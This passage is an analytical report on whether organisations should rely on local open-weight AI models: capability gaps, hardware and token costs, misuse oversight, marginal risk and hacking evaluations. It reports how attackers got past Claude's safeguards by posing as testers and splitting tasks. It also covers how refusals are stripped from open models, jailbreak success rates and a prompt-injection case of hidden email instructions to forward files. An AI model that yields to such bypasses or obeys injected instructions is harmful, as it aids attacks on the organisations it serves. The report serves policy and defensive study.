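Organisations can guard against both problems by keeping a few hundred past cases with known answers and testing each new version on them before switching. If a fault appears later, an organisation with its own copy of the model can go back to the old weights the same day. An API customer can run the same tests but can go back only if the provider still offers the old version.

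## Are local models good enough, and what do they cost?

On a broad measure of ability, the best open-weight models are about three months behind the best closed ones. They are much further behind on long tasks, and they need more memory than laptops and most office servers have, so an organisation that wants a local fallback will usually need to use a smaller, weaker model. Whether that model is good enough depends on which work the organisation has to keep going.

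### The gap in months

Researchers often express the gap between open-weight and closed models as the time since a closed model first matched the score of today's best open-weight model. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this gap on 3 December 2026 using an index that puts old and new models on one scale. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and Fable 5.2 led with 368. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. Raschka counted only models on public sale, so the gap to the best models inside the labs may be larger.

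After each open-weight release, the gap widens until the next one. Kimi was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026) extended a trend line on one index to predict when the gap would close, but warned that a single index was incomplete evidence. Raschka measured the gap on the predicted date, and it had not closed.

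Other estimates are longer. *Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, put the average lag at four months in May 2026, compared with three months in October 2025. It described the difference in ability as similar to that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch's latest estimate, from October 2026, covers only cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the best open-weight model matched the closed models of six to seven months earlier. In August, Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported that a British government institute had estimated a lag of four to seven months in the same field.

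The measured lag also depends on whether a test's questions are public. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found that open models lagged by four to six months on tests with public questions, but by eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, and their models then score better than they would on unfamiliar work. A business whose tasks look nothing like a public test should probably expect the longer lag.

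### The gap on particular tasks

Amazon (2026) published results for Ergo and its rivals on 1 December. The table shows five of the twelve tests, and higher scores are better. The first three models have open weights.

| Test | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Mistral Large 4 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's private coding test | 65.4 | 58.6 | 39.4 | 85.3 | 78.7 |
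| Amazon's private test of very long tasks | 20.5 | 13.1 | 7.5 | 60.1 | 72.6 |
| DeepSWE, a public coding test | 74.2 | 77.9 | 59.1 | 71.3 | 75.2 |
| AutomationBench-AA, office work | 70.0 | 73.3 | 57.8 | 69.5 | 76.4 |
| GDPval-AA, professional work | 86.2 | 89.0 | 86.7 | 90.8 | 84.4 |

Kimi beats Opus 5.5 by nearly 7 points on the public coding test but trails it by almost 27 on the private one. Training on public questions could explain the difference, as could Amazon's choice of tasks from its own businesses. Ergo leads the open-weight models on all three of Amazon's private tests but on only one of the nine public ones, so the private tests may suit it.

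The largest differences are on very long tasks, where small weaknesses accumulate. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time and cannot recover from a mistake finishes a 100-step task 37% of the time. At 98% per step, it finishes only 13% of the time, even though the two models can look almost equal on short tasks.

Closed models also vary widely. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* lists a test of engineering judgement on 60 tasks in which Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 50.6% and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 16.1%, slightly below Kimi K3.1 Pro at 16.7%. A firm with Gemini as its second provider would have done no better on this kind of work than one with Kimi.

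Messer wrote in October that the gap in capability had nearly closed, which is about right for short coding and office tasks but wrong for long ones. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) make the narrower claim that Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue.

Price can make up for some of the difference. Amazon says Ergo averaged $1.41 per task on the private coding test, a tenth of the cost of Opus 5.5, which would put Opus at about $14. The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) advises businesses to include the cost of retries and human review. On Amazon's figures, a firm would save about $1,270 by giving 100 tasks to Ergo instead of Opus, but would have 20 more failures. Ergo is cheaper overall only if finding and fixing each failure costs less than about $64,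 which pays for less than an hour of many programmers' time.

### What fits on a laptop, a server or a cluster

To answer quickly, a machine has to hold all of a model's weights in fast memory. The amount needed is:

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers often store each parameter in 8 or 16 bits, and users can compress it to 4 bits with some loss of quality. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026), so it needs 1,400 gigabytes of memory even at 4 bits. It uses only about 104 billion parameters for each token, which reduces computation but not memory, because the next token may need different parameters.

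| Model | Parameters | Memory at 4 bits | Memory at 8 bits | Smallest typical machine, at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 35 billion | 18 GB | 35 GB | A laptop with 32 GB of memory |
| gpt-oss-120b | About 120 billion | 60 GB | 120 GB | One 80 GB data-centre processor |
| GLM-5.4 | 750 billion | 375 GB | 750 GB | A server with eight 80 GB processors |
| Ergo | 1.1 trillion | 550 GB | 1,100 GB | The same server, with little room to spare |
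| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | 2,800 GB | Three such servers linked together, or one with eight of the newest processors |

The machine also needs memory for conversations in progress, and the amount grows with their length and the number of users. Ergo would leave 90 GB for this on a 640 GB server, which might be enough for a small team but not for a large company. Mistral Large 4 has about a trillion parameters, so it needs nearly as much memory as Ergo.

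Laptop models are better than their size suggests. On Epoch AI's index, the hosted version of Qwen 3.5 35B, released in February 2026, scored 144.9. Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic's largest model in August 2025, scored 144.7. The scores are uncertain by several points either way, and a compressed copy of Qwen on a laptop might do worse than the hosted version. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, also released in February, scored 156.6.

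Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared models by the hardware they need, using a different index. In September, the best open-weight model of any size was 3 points behind the best closed model. The best one that fitted on a single server was 10 points behind, and the best on a single graphics processor was 23 behind. Mozilla campaigns for open-source software, but the scores come from the independent tester Artificial Analysis. A small firm with one graphics processor therefore faces a much wider gap than the 3 points described in most reports of open-weight models catching up.

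Trillion-parameter models are impractical for most offices. Renting eight of Nvidia's B300 processors at the late-November price of $7.19 an hour each would cost about $58 an hour, or $504,000 a year. A firm that bought them would need more power and cooling than an ordinary office has. Amazon optimised Ergo for its own chips, and TechCrunch, quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026), thought it unclear how easily other companies could run it at first. Kimi's users have at least one alternative to Nvidia, since Huawei has announced that its chips can run K3.1 Pro.

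### What each token costs

The cost of running a model locally depends mostly on how busy the machine is:

cost per token = hourly cost of the machine ÷ tokens produced per hour

Suppose a server costs $20 an hour and can produce 2,500 tokens a second, or 9 million an hour. It costs the same whether it is working or idle.

| Share of capacity used | Tokens produced per hour | Cost per million tokens |
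|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9 million | $2.22 |
| 80% | 7.2 million | $2.78 |
| 50% | 4.5 million | $4.44 |
| 20% | 1.8 million | $11.11 |
| 0.5% | 45,000 | $444 |

Amazon charges $1 per million input tokens for Ergo and $3 per million output tokens. If the server could run a similar model at this speed, it would need to be at 74% of capacity to match the $3 price. However, customers often send far more text than they get back. With three input tokens for each output token, Amazon's total charge is $6 per million output tokens, and the server would break even at 37% of capacity. The actual break-even point is higher because the server also needs time to process the input.

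Few organisations keep their machines that busy. In a September survey, VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026) found that 81% of enterprises running AI in production said the graphics processors they used sat idle at least half the time. Hosting companies can rent out models cheaply because they can fill one customer's quiet hours with another's work and process many customers' requests together.

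Staff add to the cost of running models locally. Half the time of an engineer who costs $150,000 a year adds about $8.60 an hour, whether or not the server is in use. But costs are more predictable for those who own their servers than for those who buy from a provider. Mozilla reports that in August 2026 DeepSeek raised its price for output tokens to between 2.3 and 4.6 times the old level. The increase did not affect anyone already running DeepSeek's weights on their own machines.

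### Paying for a server that sits idle

A local fallback used only during outages is very expensive per token. In the earlier illustration, the provider was down for 43.8 hours a year, or 0.5% of the time. Even if it ran at full speed during every outage, the $20 server would produce tokens at $444 per million, about 150 times Amazon's price for Ergo.

A fallback, like a hospital's emergency generator, should be judged by its cost per hour of outage covered rather than its cost per unit of output. The server costs $175,200 a year and covers about 43 hours of outages, allowing for its own breakdowns, or roughly $4,000 per hour covered. It is worth buying if an hour of outage costs the organisation more than that. If the local model can do only half of the work, the threshold doubles to $8,000.

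Using the server for everyday work can offset part of its cost. If 20% of its capacity goes to tasks that would otherwise cost $3 per million tokens, the server saves $5.40 an hour, and the cost of each outage hour covered falls to about $2,900.

A smaller organisation can spend far less. A law office that only needs to draft letters during an outage could run a 35-billion-parameter model on a $4,000 computer. If the computer lasts four years, the office pays about $23 for each hour of outage. The computer would serve only a few people at a time, and they would have to check its drafts more carefully.

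### What a fallback must do: a bank's customer service

A fallback only has to keep a minimum service running, which is much easier than matching the best model. A useful test is whether the organisation did the same work acceptably with an older model. If its assistant ran well on the best models of 2025, an open-weight model that fits on one server today can probably replace those models for a day. But a team that gives very long programming jobs to Fable 5.2 has no comparable fallback, since Ergo completed only about a fifth of Amazon's very long tasks.

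After the June withdrawal, most customers could return to Opus 4.8, which scored 40.8 on Amazon's private coding test, compared with 65.4 for Ergo. A model can therefore be clearly behind the best and still be better than the one customers fell back on.

A bank's assistant might handle 2,000 customer conversations an hour at its busiest and write 1,500 tokens in each (all figures here are illustrative). It would then produce 3 million tokens an hour, a third of the $20 server's capacity. A model that writes out long reasoning before each reply might need five times as many tokens, and the bank would then need two servers.

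| During a busy hour | Conversations resolved without staff | Conversations passed to staff |
|---|---|---|
| Usual rented model | 1,400 | 600 |
| Local fallback | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| No model | 0 | 2,000 |

The local model resolves 50% of the conversations and the rented one 70%. With the local model as a fallback, the bank's staff would have 400 more customers to deal with than on a normal day, and some people would wait longer. Without any fallback, staff would have 1,400 more. The local model would therefore prevent about 70% of the extra load, even though it is noticeably worse than the rented one.

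The bank would also have to limit what the local model does. It could let the model report balances, block lost cards and give branch opening hours, and send disputed payments and mortgage questions to staff. Customers would lose some convenience, but a weaker model would have fewer chances to give costly wrong answers. The local model would still need a working connection to the bank's account and card systems, so it would not help if those had failed too.

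Coding scores are a poor guide for choosing the bank's model. Blair Hudson of the Commonwealth Bank of Australia sorted 452 public tests by the kinds of banking work they resemble, and warns in *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) that a leading coding model may handle long customer conversations badly. Hudson also notes that any model intended for operational use needs its own privacy, security, legal and risk reviews. The bank would have to finish these before an outage.

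### How many organisations run their own models

Surveys show that many organisations use open-weight models, but provide much less evidence of how many run the models themselves. McKinsey's *Open source technology in the age of AI* found that 63% of respondents' organisations used an open-source AI model, but many of them may have used a model hosted by another company. Mozilla reports that eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter in August 2026 had open weights, but OpenRouter sends its customers' requests to models that other companies host. VentureBeat found that 27% of enterprises could not say with confidence which of their models were open-weight.

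Working with Mozilla, the research firm SlashData surveyed developers in May 2026. Among those adding AI to their applications, 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones, with many using both. But 51% of those using open models had put them into live products, compared with 63% for closed models. These rates were nearly equal at small businesses, at 53% for open models and 54% for closed ones, but at large enterprises they were 57% and 73%.

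Developers reported more trouble with running the models than with their performance. High computing costs were a problem for 27%, security, privacy or compliance for 26%, and maintenance for 24%, while 17% said the models did not perform well enough. SlashData's Álvaro Ruiz Cubero, quoted by Mozilla, attributes the gap to missing infrastructure as well as model quality. The survey probably understates the quality problem, because developers who found open models too weak may never have adopted them. Large companies can afford servers, so the flat rate of open-model use across company sizes suggests that money alone would not solve the problem.

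Technical Review Middle East's *On-premises AI infrastructure surges amid sovereignty concerns* reports that 55% of enterprises chose on-premises infrastructure for AI because of sovereignty, privacy and compliance. This is the closest figure for local deployment, but it comes from research by Omdia and Schneider Electric, which sells power and cooling equipment for data centres. It is also not the share of organisations that run their own language models, because on-premises AI can include older systems such as fraud detectors.

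Developers in Mozilla's survey named cost and privacy as their main reasons for choosing a model. An organisation that keeps its data on site for privacy uses its local model as its main service, so it needs its own fallback for when the server breaks. It may not be able to send the same data to a rented model.

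## What oversight is lost when weights are public

The developer of an open-weight model doesn't see the requests made by a bank that self-hosts it or by a criminal who downloads the same file. People who favour controlled access, such as Anthropic's Dario Amodei, object to the criminal's unmonitored use rather than the bank's, but a public release allows both. How much the release harms society depends on how well providers control misuse of the models they rent out, and on how much the released model adds to what attackers can already do.

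### What a provider can do before and after release

| Measure | Model behind an API | Public weights |
|---|---|---|
| Watch for misuse | The provider can screen every request and compare accounts | Only the person running the model sees the requests |
| Stop a user | The provider can close the account, though the user may open another | Nobody can take the file back |
| Repair safeguards | One change applies to every user the same day | The developer can publish a safer version, but attackers can keep the old one |
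| Withdraw the model | The provider can do it within hours | Websites can stop offering the file, but existing copies still work |

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the government, warns in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a developer permanently loses these options once it releases the weights. The model may still refuse harmful requests because of its training, but people who hold the weights can often undo that training easily. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) consider taking the weights off popular websites a significant barrier to casual misusers, though not to determined ones.

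Providers' threat reports give some idea of how well controls on rented models work. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them. That November, it reported that a group it believed was backed by the Chinese state had used Claude to try to spy on about 30 organisations. The group got round Claude's safeguards by posing as security testers and dividing the work into harmless-looking tasks. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September, investigated for about ten days, closed the accounts and warned the targets, but a few of the intrusions had already succeeded.

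In the spying case, the provider's monitoring caught, though late, an attack that the model had failed to refuse. If the group had run an open-weight model on its own machines, no provider would have had the records needed to notice the campaign or warn the targets. But threat reports cover only the misuse that providers detect, so they cannot show how much goes unnoticed. A banned user can also move to another provider or to an open-weight model.

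Bengio and colleagues conclude that safeguards have become harder to bypass but that attackers still succeed at a high rate. One such jailbreak led to the withdrawal of Fable 5 in June 2026, and Anthropic responded with a new classifier. A developer whose weights were public could have trained the same classifier, but attackers running their own copies of the model would not have used it.

Controls on rented models also block legitimate work, as Hugging Face's staff found in July when closed models refused to help them investigate an attack. The controls would be useless if somebody stole the weights. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed theft as of December 2025, but cite research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the most sophisticated attackers.

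### The bank and the release

A bank that runs an open-weight model for customer service adds very little to the danger of misuse. It knows its employees, has a reputation to protect and gains nothing by helping criminals. Downloading the weights does not make them easier for others to get. The main exception is a bank that leaves its server open to strangers.

The public release that the bank relies on also serves people who want a model without safeguards. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, found that in July the site held more than 6,500 models with labels such as "uncensored" or "abliterated", meaning that somebody has removed the safeguards. In early October, Hugging Face took down a version of Z.AI's GLM-5.3 advertised for offensive hacking, but the same uploader's other unrestricted models stayed up, including another version of GLM-5.3.

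Not everyone who downloads a model without safeguards is a criminal. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a popular tool for removing them, says it merely "turns a model into an answering machine". A security team investigating an attack might need a model that doesn't refuse its questions. Hugging Face's rules forbid models designed for breaking into systems, but they don't necessarily cover a model that has only had its safeguards removed. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, points out that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves. He is more worried about ready-made versions that anyone can download.

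The bank does indirectly influence whether weights are published, since developers have more reason to publish them when businesses use them. One bank's influence is tiny, but a government that encouraged every bank to hold open weights would have more, and would need to consider what else people could do with those weights.

### Marginal risk

A release may be dangerous and still change very little. A model that explains how to break into an old computer system adds little if a search engine finds the same explanation. Researchers therefore try to estimate the marginal risk:

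marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues made this comparison central to the debate in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They asked researchers to identify a specific threat, consider existing tools and defences, and only then estimate the risk an open model would add. They found that most earlier studies of misuse had not done all of this. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) also used marginal risk in its July 2024 report on open weights. It concluded that the evidence at the time did not justify restrictions, but that the government should monitor new models and be ready to act.

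OpenAI made the most thorough public attempt at such an estimate before it released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make the model as dangerous as a skilled attacker could. They assumed an attacker who could spend at least a million dollars on computing but not build a comparable model from scratch. Further training reduced the model's refusals to nearly zero without making it less capable. The researchers also trained versions to be better at biology and at hacking, then compared them with OpenAI's closed model o3 and three Chinese open-weight models.

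The biology version beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and scored lower on the other three. On tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, it was about level with o3 and 3 to 5 points ahead of the open-weight model DeepSeek R1. In hacking, every version scored below o3, and none of the models completed a simulated attack on a network without hints. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI's safety advisers reviewed the tests and concluded that even the altered model stayed below the company's threshold for "High" capability. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level.

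OpenAI was judging its own product, but its comparison probably overstated what gpt-oss would add to attackers' abilities. Wallace and colleagues gave the rival open models no extra training, so they underestimated what attackers could already do. However, they had limited training data and simple tools, so a real attacker might have got more out of gpt-oss.

Even a perfect estimate of marginal risk can mislead if each developer compares its model only with the latest release. Suppose each release raises the expected harm by 3%. Every developer can truthfully say that its model adds little, but after 24 releases the expected harm has doubled (1.03²⁴ = 2.03). Bengio and colleagues warn about this, as do Wallace and colleagues, who recommend considering absolute risk as well.

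### Safeguards that survive release

Releasing weights would be less risky if attackers could not restore a dangerous ability. Developers can try to prevent this by keeping the relevant knowledge out of the model's training data. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of some biology data in gpt-oss's training, but the model still did as well on biology as its general ability would predict.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (*Deep Ignorance*, 2025) filtered much more strictly. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text without documents that might contain knowledge related to biological threats. The strictest filter removed 8% to 9% of all documents. The filtered models had far less knowledge of the removed topics and did as well as the others on unrelated ones.

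The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models further on scientific papers. The models resisted this for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, whereas safeguards added after a model's main training usually fail within a few hundred steps.

However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone gave it to them. Combining filtering with a second safeguard made this harder, but no defence stopped an attacker who retrained the model and also supplied the information. The tests also measured factual knowledge, which is only a rough guide to whether a model could help with a real attack. Each retraining run took about 17 hours on two processors, so the results do not show how long the filter would hold against a well-funded laboratory or a state.

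More recent work suggests that filtering may be more durable in larger models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) tested models of 35 million to 3 billion parameters that process protein sequences instead of text. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made the models worse at tasks involving viruses but not at other tasks, and this was harder to reverse in larger models. The paper still calls the protection of open-weight models an unsolved problem.

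Filtering training data will probably help less against hacking than against biological weapons. A developer can leave out papers on dangerous viruses without annoying many customers. But repairing a software flaw takes much the same knowledge as exploiting it, and customers want models that are good at programming.

### Do the models of 2026 change the conclusion?

The hacking ability of open-weight models has grown quickly since OpenAI's tests. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 shortly before Moonshot published its weights. One test simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts.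 The best American closed models averaged 28.5 steps. The simulated network had no defenders, and its designers had built in a way to attack it, so a real company's network should be harder to break into.

A separate test used 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. The most serious outcome is when an attacker can use a flaw to run code of their choosing. Kimi K3 never achieved this, while the best closed models did so for about 20 of the flaws. The two institutes also found that Kimi K3's safeguards never stopped it from attempting this work.

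GLM-5.3 followed in August. Z.AI had trained it specifically to find security flaws and held back the weights for two weeks while selected partners tested it, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It then published them under a licence that permits almost any use. OpenAI had signed the July letter in favour of open weights, but its president, Greg Brockman, responded to GLM-5.3 by warning about open-weight models with leading hacking skills, *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports.

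In April, Anthropic refused to release Claude Mythos Preview publicly because of its hacking ability. It later compared the model with GLM-5.3, which built a complete attack on a known browser flaw in 50 of 410 attempts (12%), against 56 (14%) for Mythos Preview. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) gives these figures and puts the cost of removing GLM-5.3's safeguards at about $1,200. Many attackers would not need to remove them, because simple techniques can bypass them. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), such techniques worked between 64% and 100% of the time on GLM-5.3, but none worked on Claude models with their safeguards on.

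Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.AI and benefits when people believe open weights are dangerous. But they also cite CAISI's finding that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model for hacking, and the government tests of Kimi K3 support a similar conclusion.

It is less clear how much damage GLM-5.3 has done. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who supports open models, argued in early autumn that the world would have been more or less fine even if Mythos had leaked in April. He wrote that GLM-5.3 had been public for over a month with little visible effect. A wave of critical security flaws in widely used software, known as "Black October", followed. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his argument but admits he is nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine" is the right word.

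Lambert's account does not establish that open-weight models caused the wave. Defenders and attackers both use AI to search for flaws, and both can use closed models. Finding a flaw is also only one step towards harm. Researchers at Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from visitors using Firefox, but a criminal would still have to get people to visit it.

The reassuring conclusions of 2024 and 2025 still hold for models like gpt-oss-120b, which add little to what is already available, but they don't necessarily hold for the most capable open-weight models. GLM-5.3 gave everyone an ability close to one that Anthropic had shared only with selected defenders, so its marginal risk was probably much larger than that of gpt-oss. The next model of the same ability will add much less risk because GLM-5.3 is already public.

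Controlled access therefore gives defenders time more than lasting protection. Defenders with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software in the months before GLM-5.3 appeared. But AISI estimates the lag for hacking at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025, so defenders have less time to repair what they find.

### The power to withdraw a model

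Vonk often recommends running models locally because nobody can take them away, raise their price or secretly change them. GLM-5.3 led Vonk to see a drawback of this. If Anthropic discovers that one of its models is helping criminals, it can switch the model off that evening. Z.AI cannot do this with GLM-5.3, so a hospital that depends on the model can keep using it, but so can a criminal who is using it to attack a hospital.

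No technical improvement removes this conflict, because a copy that nobody can disable works for whoever holds it. But the conflict is limited, because most of a provider's misuse controls target particular people or requests. When Anthropic closed the spies' accounts in 2025, its other customers kept their access. Users who depend on a model lose service only when a provider or government withdraws the whole model, as happened in June 2026, and a provider that can identify the misusers should rarely need to do that.

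Developers may be able to safely release the emergency model a hospital needs, because answering patients' questions or drafting letters does not require skill at attacking browsers. Z.AI chose to train GLM-5.3 for security work, but another developer could publish a model for office work without that training. A model with general programming ability would still have some hacking ability, so the developer would have to test it before release, as OpenAI did.

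The choice is harder for organisations whose work is security. Baptista and Chen report Z.AI's argument that small security teams and developers of open-source software should have advanced defensive tools, rather than a few closed developers keeping those tools to themselves. These teams need the same abilities that make a release dangerous. They would also suffer most if a provider refused them access during an attack.

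### Outside scrutiny, and who watches the provider

Supporters of open weights reply that secrecy is dangerous too, because outsiders can check an open model without asking its developer. CAISI, for example, downloaded the weights of Z.AI's earlier GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and tested the model on its own servers. Z.AI had published no results on safeguards. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model refused most openly malicious hacking requests but none of ten tasks that involved building an attack step by step. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did. On a private programming test, it did significantly worse than Claude Opus 4.6, although Z.AI had rated it above the later Opus 4.7 at coding.

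Governments can examine closed models too, if the provider cooperates. For the same assessment, CAISI tested versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models with some safeguards switched off. Universities and customers would not normally get such access. Public weights also let critics repeat a government's tests, which matters when the results have political uses. After CAISI's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted", according to NIST, the standards agency that includes CAISI.

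Outside research can also help attackers. In 2024, Andrew Arditi and colleagues found that a small part of a model's internals can determine whether it refuses a request. The finding helped researchers understand how fragile refusals are, but also became the basis for tools that remove them. Arditi told Stokel-Walker of feeling "a bit torn" about whether Hugging Face should host models altered this way.

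Another objection is that this oversight gives providers too much power. To detect misuse, a provider has to screen its customers' requests, which may include legal advice, medical records or a journalist's notes. Its power to close criminals' accounts also lets it cut off competitors, as happened in 2025 when Anthropic cut Windsurf's access to Claude. Governments can put pressure on providers too, and the February 2026 ban on Claude in US agencies showed how quickly a political dispute can affect customers. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute considers preventing a concentration of power the clearest argument for open models, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026).

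Courts, competing providers and outside auditors can restrain a provider that abuses its control, though slowly. Someone who misuses a downloaded model in private faces no comparable restraint unless the police find them. This is a good reason to keep the most dangerous abilities under control, but a much weaker reason to withhold ordinary models, because a provider has the same power over its customers whether or not the model is dangerous.

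### What a self-hosting firm can still watch

The bank can still oversee how its employees use the model after moving it to the bank's own server. It can record every request and who made it, and limit what each department may do. A provider usually sees only the bank's account. The bank also knows whether an employee who asks about breaking into a payment system works in security testing or in marketing, so it can judge some requests better than the provider could.

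But the bank sees only its own records. Anthropic could link attacks on about 30 organisations because the requests all passed through its systems, while each target would have seen only the attack on itself. Banks could share warnings with one another, as many already do for fraud, but they would have to organise it themselves.

They would also have to do the work that a provider would otherwise do. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* lists access controls, logging, monitoring, enforcement of the firm's rules, and tests in which staff try to make the model misbehave. Maor (2026) says in *The Governance Gap in Open-Weight AI and What to Do About It* that many organisations neglect the risks when they adopt open-weight models.

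Monitoring employees is not enough if the model reads messages from outside, because an attacker can hide instructions in an email or document telling the model, for example, to forward confidential files. CAISI found that no publicly known attack of this kind worked on GLM-5.2. When it used an automated system to design attacks for each model, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than the other open-weight models tested but not as long as the American closed ones. A bank using such a model should therefore require a person's approval before the model sends data or moves money, and keep the logs on a separate machine where the model cannot alter them.

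## Arrangements between renting and owning

A bank can run a model in its own building even if the developer has never published the weights. The developer can license a private copy to customers it trusts, which keeps the weights away from most criminals. An independent company can also hold the weights in escrow, releasing them only if the provider fails. Organisations that prefer to keep renting can use several providers through a gateway, which is software that routes each request to a model, or keep an open-weight model ready for emergencies.

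The table shows how well each arrangement copes with different failures if the organisation has prepared it properly.

| Failure | Private copy of a closed model | Weights in escrow | Several providers behind a gateway | Open-weight model kept ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's service is down for hours | Keeps working | Too slow to help | Helps, if the others are up and have room | Helps, with weaker results |
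| Provider goes out of business | Keeps working, without updates | Designed for this | Helps | Helps |
| Provider ends the contract | Depends on the licence | Helps only if the contract lists this as a reason for release | Helps | Helps |
| Government bans the model | The customer may have to stop using it | The ban may also block the release | Helps if the ban spares another provider | Helps if the ban spares this model |
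| Model gives wrong answers | No help | No help | Helps only if someone notices | Helps only if someone notices |

### Private copies of closed models

Since 2025, Google has let customers run its Gemini models in their own data centres, even on machines with no internet connection. Mistral and Cohere also license closed models for private use. The supplier installs the model and its serving software on the customer's machines, and can encrypt the weights so the customer can use but not copy them.

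Such a copy keeps working during an outage at the provider unless the software has to contact the provider to check the licence. A customer should find out whether it does, and what happens when the licence expires. The Pentagon's terms with Anthropic were unusually strong, since Anthropic could neither alter nor switch off the model after delivery, and few customers have the bargaining power to get the same.

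Private copies can fall behind the rented version. Slack, the workplace messaging company, described this problem in a May 2026 post on its engineering blog. From 2023 it ran closed models, including Anthropic's, in an isolated part of Amazon's cloud that hid the weights from Slack and Slack's data from the model's developer. New models often reached Amazon's standard rental service weeks or months before this private setup. Slack also struggled to get enough graphics processors, and paid for idle ones so it could handle busy periods. In mid-2024 it moved to the rental service. A company with machines in its own building would find it even harder to add capacity at short notice.

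Licensing lets a developer keep some of the control it would lose by publishing the weights. The developer cannot see what the customer asks the model, but it knows who has each copy and can refuse to supply a customer it distrusts. However, every extra site that holds the weights is another place where thieves could steal them, and nobody can recall a stolen copy.

### Weights in escrow

Businesses have used escrow for ordinary software for decades. The supplier deposits its source code, the instructions from which programmers build the software, with an independent agent. The agent releases the code to the customer if an event listed in the contract occurs, such as the supplier going bankrupt or ending support. US bankruptcy law also generally lets customers keep using technology they have licensed, even if the bankrupt supplier tries to cancel the licence.

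An AI provider would have to deposit the weights, the serving software and any separate safeguards, and replace them all whenever it changed the model. The escrow agent would need to run the deposited model to check that it worked. The customer would then need enough chips to run it (several linked servers for the largest models), and few customers could arrange that within days.

It would be more practical to release the weights to a cloud company that already runs the model for many customers. Microsoft was in roughly this position during OpenAI's crisis in November 2023.

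Little public evidence suggests that the leading providers offer this kind of escrow. Slack called its isolated setup on Amazon's cloud an "escrow" arrangement, but it was meant to hide the weights from Slack, not to release them if the supplier failed. Anthropic's promise to preserve the weights of its old models doesn't entitle customers to a copy.

Escrow can't help with an outage, because the agent must first establish that one of the agreed events has happened, which the provider may dispute. It is most useful to a customer that depends on a small supplier and has another way to keep working for a few weeks if that supplier collapses.

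### Several providers behind one gateway

After moving to Amazon's rental service, Slack gave each AI feature a list of backup models. This helped when one model was slow or overloaded, but every model on the list ran on Amazon's cloud, so an outage across that cloud could still have stopped them all. By early 2026 Slack had added Google's cloud. Its gateway switches between models as follows:

1. It measures how long each model takes to start answering and how many requests fail.
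2. If either figure crosses a limit, the gateway sends that model's requests to a backup.
3. It keeps sending a few requests to the troubled model to see whether it has recovered.
4. As those requests succeed, it gradually sends more.

The last step keeps a recovering service from being overloaded, as happened to one of Google's regions in June 2025. Slack's gateway also treats a very slow model as a failed one, because a summary is useless if it arrives after the reader has given up.

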